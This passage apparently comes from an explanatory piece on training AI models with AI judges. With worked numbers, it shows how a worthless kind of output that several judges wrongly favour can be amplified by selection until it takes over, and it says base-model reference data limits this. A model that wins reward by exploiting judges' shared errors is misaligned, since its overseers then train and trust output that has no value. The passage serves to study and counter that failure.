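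Suppose two judges each give 3 to their own favourite kind of output and 0 to the other's favourite. Both give 3 to a third, worthless kind that makes up 0.1% of the base model's outputs. The two favourites start with equal shares, each judge makes half the choices, and each choice is among many candidates. Selection then multiplies the odds of the worthless kind by about 1.9 per round, so its share reaches 39% after ten rounds and eventually 100%. It would still take over eventually if both judges gave it 2.5, which is less than they give their favourites.

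Such shared errors are realistic. In Zhou's experiments, judges from different developers accepted many of the same wrong answers. Reference data counters these errors because it works even when the judges agree. If half of each training set were base-model outputs, the worthless kind would level off at about 0.9%.
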